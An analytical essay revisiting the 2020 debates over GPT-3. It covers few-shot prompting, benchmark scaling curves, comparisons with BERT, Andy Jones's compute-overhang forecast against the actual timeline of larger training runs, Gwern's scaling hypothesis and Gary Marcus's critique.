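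LAMBADA, the last-word test, shows how examples can help without teaching a model anything about the subject. Nothing in the ordinary format indicates that the passage ends with the next word, so a model that continues text gives some probability to words that would carry the sentence further. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions to make clear that one word was needed. GPT-3 scored 76.2% in the ordinary format with no examples. In the new format, it scored 72.5% with one example and 86.4% with several. They suggest that one example may be too few for a model to recognise the pattern. GPT-3 presumably understood the stories equally well each time, and the examples showed that the answer was a single word. But the same change lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so using the examples is itself a skill that improves with size.

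janus, a pseudonymous writer who experimented heavily with GPT-3, found much the same with translation from French. nostalgebraist summarised the results in the 2021 essay *larger language models may disappoint you*. Without examples, GPT-3 often did not attempt a translation at all, and produced a blank line or more French instead. When it did attempt one, the quality seemed to be about as good as with examples. OpenAI had reported only average scores, which can't distinguish a model that translates everything badly from one that translates well half the time and does nothing the other half. Once the prompt was clear enough, further examples made no difference. A single example could even do harm, because the model sometimes treated its content as relevant to the next sentence.

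This is strong evidence that GPT-3 was not learning to translate from the examples, and a hundred sentence pairs are too few to learn French from anyway. In his later review, nostalgebraist wrote that the word "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion, and he was right about most of OpenAI's benchmarks. janus did not go as far, and thought that a model continuing a long story really does learn from the prompt, because it has to take account of what the story has revealed about its characters. The invented verbs are also an example of learning from the prompt, though a modest one.

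### Smooth loss and uneven tasks

GPT-3's loss fell almost exactly as the power law predicted, and its average benchmark score rose steadily with model size. But most of this regularity disappears in the paper's appendix, which plots each task separately. In the comment thread, nostalgebraist called these plots the clearest evidence on whether few-shot learning would keep improving.

He sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves. Some curves had levelled off by 175 billion parameters, below the scores of fine-tuned models. These included the curves for WiC, OpenBookQA, at least five of the six reading comprehension tests and a test of everyday physics. Other curves were so noisy that the gains from scale might be large or close to zero. He found the trend more encouraging in many of the translation tasks, in tests where the model supplies a missing word or ending, and in COPA, ARC and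 Winogrande, which test common sense and school science.

dxu looked at the same plots and saw sudden improvements where nostalgebraist saw plateaus and noise:

| Task | What the model must do | nostalgebraist | dxu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions about a passage | Too noisy to tell | Flat from 2.6 to 13 billion parameters, then a jump |
| CB | Judge whether a writer is committed to a claim | Too noisy to tell | Noise up to 13 billion, then a jump |
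| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | Too noisy to tell | Noise up to 2.6 billion, then steady gains |
| ANLI | Judge whether one statement follows from another | Mostly flat | In the hardest round, noise up to 13 billion, then a jump |
| Arithmetic | Solve short sums | Appears late and noisily | Mostly flat up to 6.7 billion, then rapid gains |

dxu drew attention to two explanations for a flat curve. The transformer might be fundamentally unsuited to the task, or the model might still be below the size at which performance takes off. nostalgebraist seemed to assume the first, although several tasks had just taken off. He replied that the point about jumps had struck him as fair until he went back to the graphs, where he saw the bouncing around that he would expect from too little data per point. He did not think that arguing further about how to read them would be productive.

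The CB set used for such plots has only 57 questions, so a score of 75% has a standard error of about six points, and even a large jump may be mostly luck. BoolQ has more than 3,000 questions, so its standard error is below one point, and GPT-3's score on it rose by about seven points between 13 and 175 billion parameters. nostalgebraist was therefore right to distrust the CB curve, but too quick to treat BoolQ the same way. OpenAI trained only one model of each size, so there may still have been other sources of noise.

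nostalgebraist also expected that few-shot learning would probably not close the remaining gaps on the flat tasks, and this has held up badly. DROP was one of his five flat reading comprehension tests, with questions that require counting or simple calculation. GPT-3 scored 36.5 on it, against almost 90 for the best fine-tuned system. According to OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4 scored 80.9 in 2023 with three examples in the prompt. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions. GPT-3 had scored 79.3% with examples and 78.9% without, and the fine-tuned record was 85.6%. GPT-4 scored 95.3% with ten examples, almost exactly the human score. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and it changed more than the size, so these results don't show that scale alone closed the gaps. They do count heavily against the idea that transformers were unsuited to the tasks.

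### What anyone had predicted

Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI had made a prediction with GPT-2 and confirmed it with GPT-3. This is compatible with everything in nostalgebraist's post. An expected result can still be informative if people had not been sure of it. One commenter had read some of the earlier papers on large transformers and still suspected, "deep down", that some hidden limit would stop the trend. GPT-3 raised this commenter's confidence that people could keep scaling language models from 60% to 90%, and their estimated chance of being within five years of some sort of transformative AI from about 20% to 30%.

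dxu asked nostalgebraist what his experience in machine learning would have led him to predict about a 175-billion-parameter model. If he had had no clear expectation, dxu argued, then his lack of surprise was only hindsight. nostalgebraist gave three predictions. He would have expected better text prediction, because each earlier increase in size had brought it. He would have expected similar gains on benchmarks, and he would have expected fine-tuned models to stay well ahead of models that only had a prompt.

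dxu thought the first two trivial, as they said only that existing trends would continue to some unknown degree. This was a reasonable complaint, but dxu's side had nothing more precise to offer. It also missed what nostalgebraist was claiming. He thought that even a language model of 1.5 billion parameters had a real, if noisy, understanding of what most of the benchmarks test, and he had seen it for himself in tens of thousands of samples. He compared himself to a dog owner who reads a badly designed study of whether dogs feel empathy for people. The owner criticises the method, and then has to defend himself against people who take him for a sceptic about dogs.

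In his third prediction, nostalgebraist wrote that a few days spent preparing labelled examples of a task would get him better results than anything he could do without them, and that people would always prefer fine-tuning. Two weeks later, OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 to users who could only prompt it. In his later review, he admits that this "blindsided" him. He had assumed that nobody would seriously use few-shot prompts in practice, and that OpenAI only meant them to illustrate what the model knew.

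This was probably his worst misjudgement in the post. Nearly everyone now uses these models by writing requests in ordinary language. Models are still fine-tuned, but the labs now do it. They train a model once to follow instructions in general, so users don't each have to train it for a particular task.

Gwern's contribution to the thread was mostly abuse. He compared nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", the proverbial hostile referee, for complaining about which of dozens of benchmarks the paper should have discussed. When nostalgebraist asked what the paper's main significance was, Gwern accused him of feigning ignorance, because he thought the implications of the scaling curves and of meta-learning were obvious. Another commenter called this antagonistic and uncalled for. Elsewhere, Gwern made the much better argument that OpenAI's scores were too low.

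### How prompts hid ability

Gwern compared using GPT-3 to training a superintelligent cat, which can do the trick but sometimes won't. He thought several of the disappointing scores in OpenAI's paper came from poor prompts or from the vocabulary problem that hurt the model's arithmetic.

WiC (Word in Context) became the test case. The model must decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "admit" in "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors". GPT-3 scored 49.4% in the paper, slightly worse than chance. nostalgebraist had listed WiC first among the flat tasks. A commenter replied that an engineer named Matt Brockman had already closed half the gap between GPT-3 and fine-tuned models just by changing the prompt.

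In *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context*, Brockman (2023) later reran the test on the original GPT-3, which OpenAI sold as Davinci, and on three successors. The prompts contained ten solved examples, each of which explained what the word meant in each sentence and then compared the two meanings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three layouts of the same material.

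| Model | Plain text | Structured data (JSON) | Imitation computer code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davinci (original) | 60 | 57 | 55 |
| text-davinci-001 | 61 | 58 | 52 |
| text-davinci-002 | 39 | 63 | 65 |
| text-davinci-003 | 68 | 69 | 67 |

Gwern was right that the original score understated the model's ability, though only slightly. A score of 60% is only ten points better than guessing, and a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a much smaller model from 2018, gets about 70%. In the third row, text-davinci-002 seems worse than guessing with one layout and fairly competent with another, so a score from a single layout can be misleading. Brockman adds that OpenAI might have included the test questions when training the later models, in which case some of their improvement would not be real.

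janus gave a more striking example in a comment on nostalgebraist's 2021 essay. When janus described in plain English how to sort a list of five whole numbers, GPT-3 got 28% of the lists right. Ten solved examples raised this to 50%. But a prompt in the style of documentation for the programming language Python, with no examples at all, raised it to 76%. Anyone who had tried only the first prompt would have concluded that GPT-3 could hardly sort.

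nostalgebraist's essay explains why this should happen. Training had rewarded GPT-3 for predicting what a writer would put next, and many writers are ignorant, careless or joking. A good predictor has to reproduce their mistakes. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model can't do the task, or that it has taken the prompt for the kind of text in which a wrong answer would come next.

A score from a prompt depends both on how well the model does the task and on how well it guesses what the person wants. nostalgebraist concluded that prompting underestimates what any one model can do but can overestimate how much models gain from size. Larger models are better at guessing what people want, and readers attribute the whole improvement to greater skill at the task. When people tried many prompts, they used their own knowledge of language to find one that worked, so the result reflected their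 ability as well as the model's.

nostalgebraist preferred what he called ecological evaluation, which he compared to putting food at the end of a maze and seeing whether a mouse can find it. Researchers would train the model a little on the task, or train a small program to use the model's internal calculations, so that the whole system gained something by getting the answer right. The user evhub objected that such training might also fail to reveal an ability the model had. nostalgebraist agreed that the method gave only a lower bound on the model's ability, but said the same was true of a maths exam, which a student who knows the material can fail on a bad day.

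Another commenter defended OpenAI's simple method, arguing that tailoring a prompt to each task makes comparisons between tasks unfair, and that in the extreme case the prompt may contain the solution. A fixed format with a set number of examples at least keeps the amount of help constant. This is a good reason to report such scores, as long as nobody treats them as a measure of the model's knowledge.

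### The comparison with BERT

Before GPT-3, Google's BERT was the standard transformer for language tests, and researchers routinely fine-tuned it for each task. Its larger version, BERT-Large, has about 340 million parameters, roughly one five-hundredth as many as GPT-3. nostalgebraist observed that GPT-3 with a prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large on most of the tasks where OpenAI compared the two. He thought this could mean either that GPT-3 was far more capable than its scores suggested, or that the equivalent of 499 extra copies of BERT had added hardly any intelligence, which would be a dramatic failure of scaling. He wrote that no amount of prompting could show which explanation was correct.

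The comparison comes from SuperGLUE. These are the accuracy scores that Brown and colleagues report, in percent:

| Test | GPT-3, 32 examples in the prompt | BERT-Large, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| CB | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| COPA | 92.0 | 70.6 |
| RTE | 69.0 | 71.7 |
| WiC | 49.4 | 69.6 |
| WSC | 80.1 | 64.6 |
| MultiRC | 30.5 | 24.1 |
| ReCoRD | 90.2 | 71.3 |

GPT-3 does "about as well" as BERT on average, scoring 71.8 to BERT's 69.0, but the two are level only on BoolQ and RTE. GPT-3 is 15 to 21 points ahead on COPA, WSC and ReCoRD, where the answer is roughly a natural continuation or a missing piece of the text. It is 20 points behind on WiC, which requires comparing two sentences. BERT also had more examples to learn from. Some SuperGLUE tests come with only a few hundred training examples, as nostalgebraist noted, but others have thousands, and GPT-3 saw 32.

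When nostalgebraist published the essay in November 2021, he added that he had been wrong to say nobody knew which explanation was right. A paper from March of that year had described P-tuning, a method that uses training to adjust the prompt, which is represented as numbers that need not correspond to any words. P-tuning made GPT models about as good on SuperGLUE as BERT models of a similar size. So at BERT's size, at least, GPT models had the ability all along, and ordinary prompts failed to bring it out. He knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

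This correction supports the enthusiasts' case more than he acknowledged. If ordinary prompts hid much of what small GPT models could do, they probably also hid much of what GPT-3 could do, in which case its tie with BERT was not evidence that scaling had failed. The correction does not show how much GPT-3 had gained from its size, so the complaint about OpenAI's method still holds on that point. In his review of the first post, nostalgebraist still thought that "Our 175B model can do as well as BERT" was an underwhelming punchline, and if anything an argument against prompting.

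### Whether larger models were smarter

The argument about measurement rested on nostalgebraist's view that most of the great advance in language models had come with the smallest of the new transformers. In this view, enlarging the models mostly removed noise, so they did the same things more reliably but gained no fundamentally new strengths.

He based this partly on how loss works. Raising the probability of the correct token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss at that position by 0.69 nats, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore rewards a model for becoming passable at everything before it excels at any one thing. If so, a small model should already have a weak form of most abilities, and few abilities should jump suddenly as models grow.

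OpenAI had published a graph with the comment that models of 100 million parameters think every American president is George Washington, while models of 3 billion understand the order. nostalgebraist tested this by giving GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates in office and checking the probabilities they assigned to each next name. The small models rarely ranked the right name first, but it was often in their top ten. The apparent new understanding at 3 billion parameters was at least partly a gradual improvement that had finally brought the right name to first place.

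He soon had to qualify this too, adding in the published version that he had written it without knowing about BIG-bench, a large collection of difficult tests. Its organisers had shown early results in May 2021, including two tasks on which performance improved smoothly as models grew and two on which it improved abruptly at around 100 billion parameters.

In a reply to the essay, janus argued that long tasks follow the same arithmetic that makes all-or-nothing test scores jump. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will finish the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it succeeds more than a third of the time, and at 99.9% about nine times in ten. nostalgebraist said he had not thought of this argument. He asked why, if the argument was correct, the general quality of a model's writing improved so smoothly. He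 suggested that most tokens in ordinary text are easy and that an odd choice of word rarely ruins it. But he thought the argument might explain why the ability to do arithmetic had appeared so suddenly.

I would expect this to matter most for long pieces of work, which is where the essay was most pessimistic.

 nostalgebraist quoted a GPT-3 sample that begins as an accurate encyclopedia entry on the sixth Harry Potter film. It then invents a plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up in the hospital wing, and ends as a cheerful film review. Larger models, he wrote, go on for longer before they fail, "and they fall exactly as hard". He expected GPT-4 to bring Dumbledore back from the dead a little less often. He also expected larger models to stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and thought that little would come of it.

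By janus's arithmetic, a model mostly needs to go longer between failures to finish long tasks, so "de-noising" was a poor reason to expect little. OpenAI's later models produced important mathematics, which counts against the forecast about reasoning. It counts less clearly against the underlying view, because those models differed from earlier ones in much more than size.

In the comments, nostalgebraist described his own reasoning as a game between a babbler, which produces plausible sentences much as GPT does, and a critic, which throws most of them away. GPT-3 had no critic, so once it had written a bad step, it treated that step as part of the text and continued from it. He therefore suspected that a language model would reason better as one part of a larger system. janus, who was far more optimistic about scaling, also saw GPT as the starting point for such a system. Later models do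 much of the critic's work themselves when they write out their reasoning, find a mistake and start again. They needed further training to do this, so nostalgebraist was right that text prediction wasn't enough, though the same transformer turned out to be able to do both jobs.

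## The overhang argument: money, hardware and conviction

nostalgebraist and his critics argued about what a much larger GPT would be able to do. Andy Jones was more worried about how soon somebody would build one. In late July 2020, Jones wrote that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

To show that there was an overhang, Jones had to establish that the money and hardware for a much more powerful model already existed, and that GPT-3 would persuade the people who controlled them to build one.

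### The price of a larger model

Jones started with budgets, estimating that OpenAI had spent $5 million on compute for GPT-3 and perhaps $10 million on labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, for a combined total that he rounded to $100 billion. A billion-dollar project to build a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 would take 1% of that. Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that he considered much further from the market.

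He also thought that $5 million was far too much for the computation involved. A company needs about 33 of Nvidia's V100 chips to reach one petaflop/s, if each does 30 trillion operations a second. At $10,000 a chip they cost $333,000, and if the company writes that off over a year, a petaflop/s-day costs about $900, which Jones rounded up to $1,000. But a gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, cost only $1,000 and could in theory do 125 trillion operations a second with its tensor cores, circuits built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Eight of those cost $8,000, or about $22 per petaflop/s-day over the same period, which Jones rounded to $25.

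The cheaper card accounts for a factor of ten in this saving, and the higher speed for a factor of four. The speed was the more doubtful assumption, because a large run never keeps its chips at their theoretical maximum. GPT-3's run reached only about a fifth of it, close to the 30 trillion operations per second that Jones had assumed for the expensive chip. The $25 figure also leaves out electricity, networking and the rest of the computer. Jones offered it only as a lower bound and suspected that other bottlenecks kept anyone from reaching it, since otherwise GPT-3 would have appeared much sooner.

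The two prices give these bills for larger runs:

| Training compute | Petaflop/s-days | At $1,000 each | At $25 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 364,000 | $364 million | $9 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 3.6 million | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

Jones himself estimated that the last run would cost $1 billion, but he had rounded its size down to a million petaflop/s-days, which is only 275 times GPT-3. At the unrounded size and his own higher price, the run would have cost $3.6 billion. The error makes little difference, because $3.6 billion is still less than 4% of what the three companies were spending in a year.

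One commenter objected that researchers train a model many times with different settings, so the cost of a single run understates the total. Gwern replied that OpenAI had apparently trained the largest GPT-3 only once. The company had declined to retrain it even to remove test questions that had leaked into the training data, and the scaling laws had made a single attempt much less risky.

Newer chips eventually brought prices into Jones's range. GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra about $30 million, counting electricity and the share of the hardware's cost that the training used up. Given their estimated compute, that is roughly $165 and $50 per petaflop/s-day. Gemini Ultra used more than 100 times GPT-3's compute, so a run of the size Jones had in mind eventually cost a small fraction of the billion dollars he had allowed. These figures exclude salaries and failed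 experiments, and a company must buy or rent a whole cluster before it can use one for a few months. By 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

### Data, chips and running costs

Jones also briefly considered limits other than money. He expected a run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute to need about 10 trillion tokens, and thought the world's 130 million books alone held more than that. He was right that companies could find enough text, but they used more than he expected. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 120 times as many as GPT-3. For a model with 405 billion parameters, that implies nearly 16 trillion training tokens, in a run an eighth of the size Jones was considering.

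He also mentioned the scaling-laws paper's prediction that the curve would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, but suspected he had misunderstood it. He worried too about GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. The computation needed to relate tokens to one another grows with the square of the window's length, so he doubted that novel-length windows would come soon, although he saw plenty of plausible fixes. By 2023 some commercial models could take in a whole novel.

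He found networking harder to judge. He wrote that connecting 500,000 V100s is an entirely different challenge from connecting 500. He thought people could design algorithms to work around the problem, but that testing them might take more than a few months. This seems about right. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models whose developers spread training across several clusters. It also attributes about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2020 to longer runs, which need no extra chips.

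Chip supply was a more serious obstacle to much larger runs within months. Jones estimated that the chips for GPT-3 were worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. A run 100 times larger would therefore take a whole quarter's sales, even if it lasted a year, and several companies trying at once could exhaust the supply. Google was less exposed because it designed its own chips. In May 2022, Gwern described a continuing shortage, with many people unable to get newer chips and five-year-old V100s still in heavy use. But a run ten times larger than GPT-3 would have needed only a tenth of one quarter's sales, so the shortage doesn't explain why nobody published one in the two years after GPT-3.

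Jones estimated running costs from OpenAI's figure of 0.4 kilowatt-hours for 100 pages of GPT-3's writing. He guessed that hardware cost five times as much as the electricity and got about 500 pages to the dollar. Multiplying the cost by 1,000 gave $2 a page for the larger model, still cheap next to a human writer. That estimate is too high, because running costs depend on parameter count, and 1,000 times more training compute doesn't mean 1,000 times more parameters. On DeepMind's later advice, which came to about 20 training tokens per parameter, the model would have only about nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, and a page would cost about two cents.

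Gwern thought the low cost of running a trained model was the terrifying part. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two, so the computation that trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens could have generated 900 billion tokens. Anyone who trains a powerful model therefore already has the hardware to run many copies of it. Gwern called this the "neural net overhang".

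A commenter found the expense of training reassuring because it would keep a model from quickly retraining itself into something smarter. Gwern replied that a model could improve in cheaper ways, such as learning new tasks from a few examples or training smaller models to imitate it. The next full model might also be much cheaper to train. When OpenAI retrained its Dota 2 system from scratch, the new version beat the original 98% of the time after only 20% of the training. But people had supplied the lessons from the first attempt, so the result is better evidence of what a well-run lab can do than of an AI improving itself.

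The last constraint was profit. If many companies trained similar models, competition would push prices down, and nothing protects a trained model the way a patent protects a drug. In the post, Jones doubted that this would matter while there was so much human work to replace. He soon took it more seriously, telling Ajeya Cotra in *All of Andy Jones's Comments + Replies* that his expectations about spending depended on competition. If AI services became monopolies, they could reinvest their revenue and billion-dollar runs seemed plausible, but if competitors could easily copy them, he expected slower growth. Cotra thought a handful of large competitors more likely than either extreme, which is roughly how the industry has turned out.

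### Conviction as the scarce input

None of this explains why even a tenfold increase took so long. Jones had written that tech executives only needed to stop thinking of language processing as "cutesy blue-sky research". That change in thinking turned out to be the hard part, as Gwern had expected.

A commenter asked why Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer, hadn't already trained such models in private. Gwern answered that Google's labs weren't stupid but didn't believe in scaling as Sutskever and Amodei did. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a longer version of this answer and quotes Sutskever as saying that the ideas, and later the data and compute, had all been there, but conviction was missing.

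In Gwern's account, OpenAI was making a start-up's bet that it knew an important secret, which was that simple methods and large networks would produce abilities that earned the money for still larger networks. It had little to lose, because it could never have beaten DeepMind by DeepMind's own methods. Gwern thought Google Brain, Google's other main AI lab, was too practical for such expensive speculation. It would dabble in projects like GShard, an enormous translation model, mostly because it expected to use the work in Google Translate. DeepMind held the weak scaling hypothesis and had secure funding from Google, so it could take its time. It was willing to spend heavily once it had a method that scaled, such as AlphaZero for board games, but it wouldn't risk the whole company on one.

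Gwern offered this "as far as I can tell" and had no inside information. He inferred DeepMind's beliefs from its interest in neuroscience and from systems like Agent57, an Atari-playing program that combined many separate techniques. He pointed to the scorn for scaling among machine-learning researchers on Twitter. He also cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said that having less compute than its rivals kept the company small and focused. Altman was hardly a neutral witness. Gwern's most concrete evidence was that nothing had appeared. By 26 October 2020, no new dense model had even exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG. (A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. GShard had 600 billion, but used only a few of them at a time.)

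Five months without a larger published model was weak evidence about what the labs were training. In a footnote to the same essay, Gwern advises readers to assume that a newly published paper is more than six months behind the best unpublished work. DeepMind had trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and twice GPT-3's compute, by December 2020, but did not publish it for another year.

Some runs earlier than GPT-3 don't fit the account well either. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, and Google Brain's chatbot Meena each used about a third of GPT-3's compute. Meena was a language model and came out four months before GPT-3, even though Google Brain was supposedly too practical for such large runs.

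Incentives could also explain much of the difference without any disagreement about AI. One commenter couldn't see what Google would use GPT-3 for, since it would probably cost far more to run than Gmail's existing text prediction and add little. Gwern thought better representations of text would be worth billions in search and advertising, and another user pointed out that Google already used BERT in search. Somebody else asked Jones whether there wasn't at least a 30% chance that Google was right to hold back. Jones agreed, but said the other 70% was easily worth a billion dollars. That answer assumes the winner would keep the profits, and the person who asked had already warned that competitors would catch up.

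Gwern's essay also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the only real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could work. Once everyone knew that, other countries would need only a few years to build one. Wiener's reasoning fits Jones's forecast better than Gwern's. It implies that OpenAI's rivals should have started work as soon as it published GPT-3's results in May, whereas Gwern expected them to see the results and still not believe that scaling worked.

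He had a historical reason to think that useful hardware can go unused for years. Moravec had observed in 1998 that supercomputers powerful enough for AI would exist long before AI researchers were allowed to use them, because their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two gaming cards with a list price of $500 each. Gwern goes further and claims that the world's computing resources would have been enough for GPT-3 "decades ago", which is true only if somebody could have pooled a large share of the world's computers. The fastest supercomputer of late 2000 would have needed about 2,000 years to train GPT-3, and the fastest of late 2010 nearly four.

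### When the larger runs came

Nine months after Jones's post, a reader observed that nobody had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Google had published Switch, another model that used only a few of its parameters at a time. Switch had many times more parameters than GPT-3, but Epoch AI puts its training compute at about a quarter of GPT-3's.

Jones agreed, called his own post "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not having made more concrete predictions. He now took "measured in months" to mean 18 months at most. He still saw a substantial chance of something ten times larger within that time, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely. He wrote that one of his mistakes was to treat his own reaction to GPT-3, which included changing careers, as fairly typical. He still believed that companies could run AI projects on vastly larger budgets, but persuading the people who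 controlled the budgets was much harder than he had thought, and he was "not unhappy about this".

The 18 months ran out in January 2022, and the revised forecast failed too. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

| Model | Developer | Published | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 1.2× |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 2.8× |
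| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 2× |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | December 2021 | 3.2× |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 8× |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 67× |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 160× |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 120× |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 1,500× |

It took almost 15 months for anyone to publish a language model that matched GPT-3's compute. Epoch AI also lists Google's FLAN, from September 2021, at more than six times GPT-3's compute, but this is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figure of 1.2 times for LaMDA, since FLAN was a fine-tuned version of LaMDA's base model. Either way, nobody had published a model trained with ten times GPT-3's compute by the deadline.

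The first publicly known run above ten times GPT-3's compute appears to be GPT-4's, which OpenAI finished in August 2022 and revealed the following March. It was already most of the way to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was probably the first to pass 100 times, in December 2023, but Epoch AI rates its compute estimate as imprecise because it combines hardware details with a guess from benchmark scores. The date for Llama 3.1-405B is firmer because Meta disclosed both the parameter count and the amount of training text. The first hundredfold run therefore came between three and a half and just over four years after GPT-3. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3 as the first model above 10^26 operations, or about 320 times GPT-3's compute. At an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, Grok-3 was also the first known model to pass 1,000 times GPT-3's compute.

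These dates look much like ordinary growth. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1 times a year from 2010 to May 2024. At that rate, compute would have reached a hundred times GPT-3's level in the late summer of 2023 and a thousand times in the spring of 2025, within a few months of when it did. The measured rate includes some of the years being predicted, but Epoch AI's earlier study, which ended in 2022, had also found growth of about four times a year. If GPT-3 had revealed a large overhang that companies then rushed to use up, compute should have jumped above the trend, but it fell below it for the first two years.

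Jones was therefore right that the money was available but wrong about how people would respond. Gwern's doubt about an arms race held up for about two and a half years. In 2020 he had suggested watching whether organisations outside the usual group of large labs would join in. By mid-2022 several had, including AI21 Labs in Israel and the Chinese companies Baidu and Inspur. But their models were only roughly the scale of GPT-3 or a few times larger, and none of these organisations had attempted a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

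In 2022, a commenter on Jones's post asked Gwern whether the big labs now accepted the scaling hypothesis. He replied that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved enormously towards scaling. DeepMind had done so fairly quickly, judging by when it had apparently started Gopher, and Google Brain perhaps somewhat later. Organisational problems now seemed to him a bigger obstacle than lack of belief in scaling, because neither lab could get products out and researchers kept leaving for start-ups. Facebook's lab puzzled him because it bought large amounts of hardware and did its most interesting work by scaling, while its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, still scoffed at the idea.

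In his May 2022 retrospective, he expected $10 million training runs to become an ordinary expense. He also predicted that PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would mark the peak in parameter count for dense models, because DeepMind's new scaling laws favoured more data over more parameters. Llama 3.1-405B later used about 15 times PaLM's compute with a quarter fewer parameters.

Gwern got the race itself wrong in that retrospective, expecting the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. A later note on the page calls this his most important wrong prediction. In the 2020 essay he had asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment" and invest aggressively. By his later account, that moment came with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT was a somewhat improved model with a more convenient web page,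 and nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular it would become. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 by then. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded by merging Google Brain with DeepMind and setting the combined lab to work on Gemini.

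## The charge that sceptics kept moving the goalposts

Jones had put a rough date on his forecast, so a reader could tell him nine months later that it was failing. In the "Critiquing the Critics" section of *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern complains that the experts who doubted scaling never put numbers on their predictions. He also accuses them of having been wrong throughout the 2010s and of calling each new result trivial or obvious once it had arrived.

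He says eminent researchers routinely warned from 2014 to 2016 that brute force couldn't work and that hype might bring on an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. He knew of few who had since admitted their mistake. He compares their tone with that of a 1940 *Scientific American* article, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", which told readers not to lose sleep over the atomic bomb when the British bomb project had already begun.

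He has some questions for anyone still certain that AGI has almost no chance of arriving in the next few decades:

- Did you predict abilities like GPT-3's, in writing?
- Is this how you would expect AI to look in the decades before it fails?
- What specific task, and what specific number, would change your mind?
- How would the world look different if these systems were not on a path to success?

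Asking for a task and a number is the most useful of these, because someone who can't name any result that would change their mind isn't making a forecast. Gwern thought this was true of most AI researchers. He wrote that they would say the same things in public about AI risk whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. If so, their reassurances are not evidence against it.

The charge is hard to check because the main text names five early believers but none of the accused experts. In May 2022 Gwern restated it as a sequence in which people first scoffed at GPT-3's moderate gains on benchmarks, then claimed to have predicted them all along, and finally found it boringly obvious that larger models do better. But he doesn't show that the same people held all three opinions, and the sequence would look much the same if different people had spoken up at different times.

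Gary Marcus is a better test case. He published the exact questions he thought exposed the models' weaknesses, so other people could ask them again.

### Marcus's questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

Marcus is a cognitive scientist who had founded two AI companies. His *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, treated GPT-2 as an experiment on an old dispute. Nativists such as the linguist Noam Chomsky think the mind starts with built-in structure, for example for grammar or for tracking objects. Empiricists, in the tradition of John Locke, think experience supplies nearly everything. GPT-2 had no built-in grammar or ideas of space, time or objects, and learned only from 40 gigabytes of text, so Marcus considered it about as close to Locke's blank slate as anyone could get.

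Marcus praised GPT-2's fluency and its ability to stick to a topic. But when he gave it a prompt in which two trophies were on a table and another was added, it put the total at five. It continued "I grew up in Hamburg" with a line about speaking fluent English. Marcus concluded that the experiment had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. A month later, *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) proposed one such approach, a hybrid system that would reason with explicit knowledge and with cognitive models, meaning internal representations of what things in the world are like and how they behave.

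Marcus also attacked the pretraining thesis directly. Sutskever had told *The New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that prediction is only one component of comprehension, since people constantly understand sentences they would never have predicted, such as Shakespeare's comparison of somebody to a summer's day. This shows that people can understand without predicting well, but it doesn't refute Sutskever's claim that nothing could predict perfectly without understanding.

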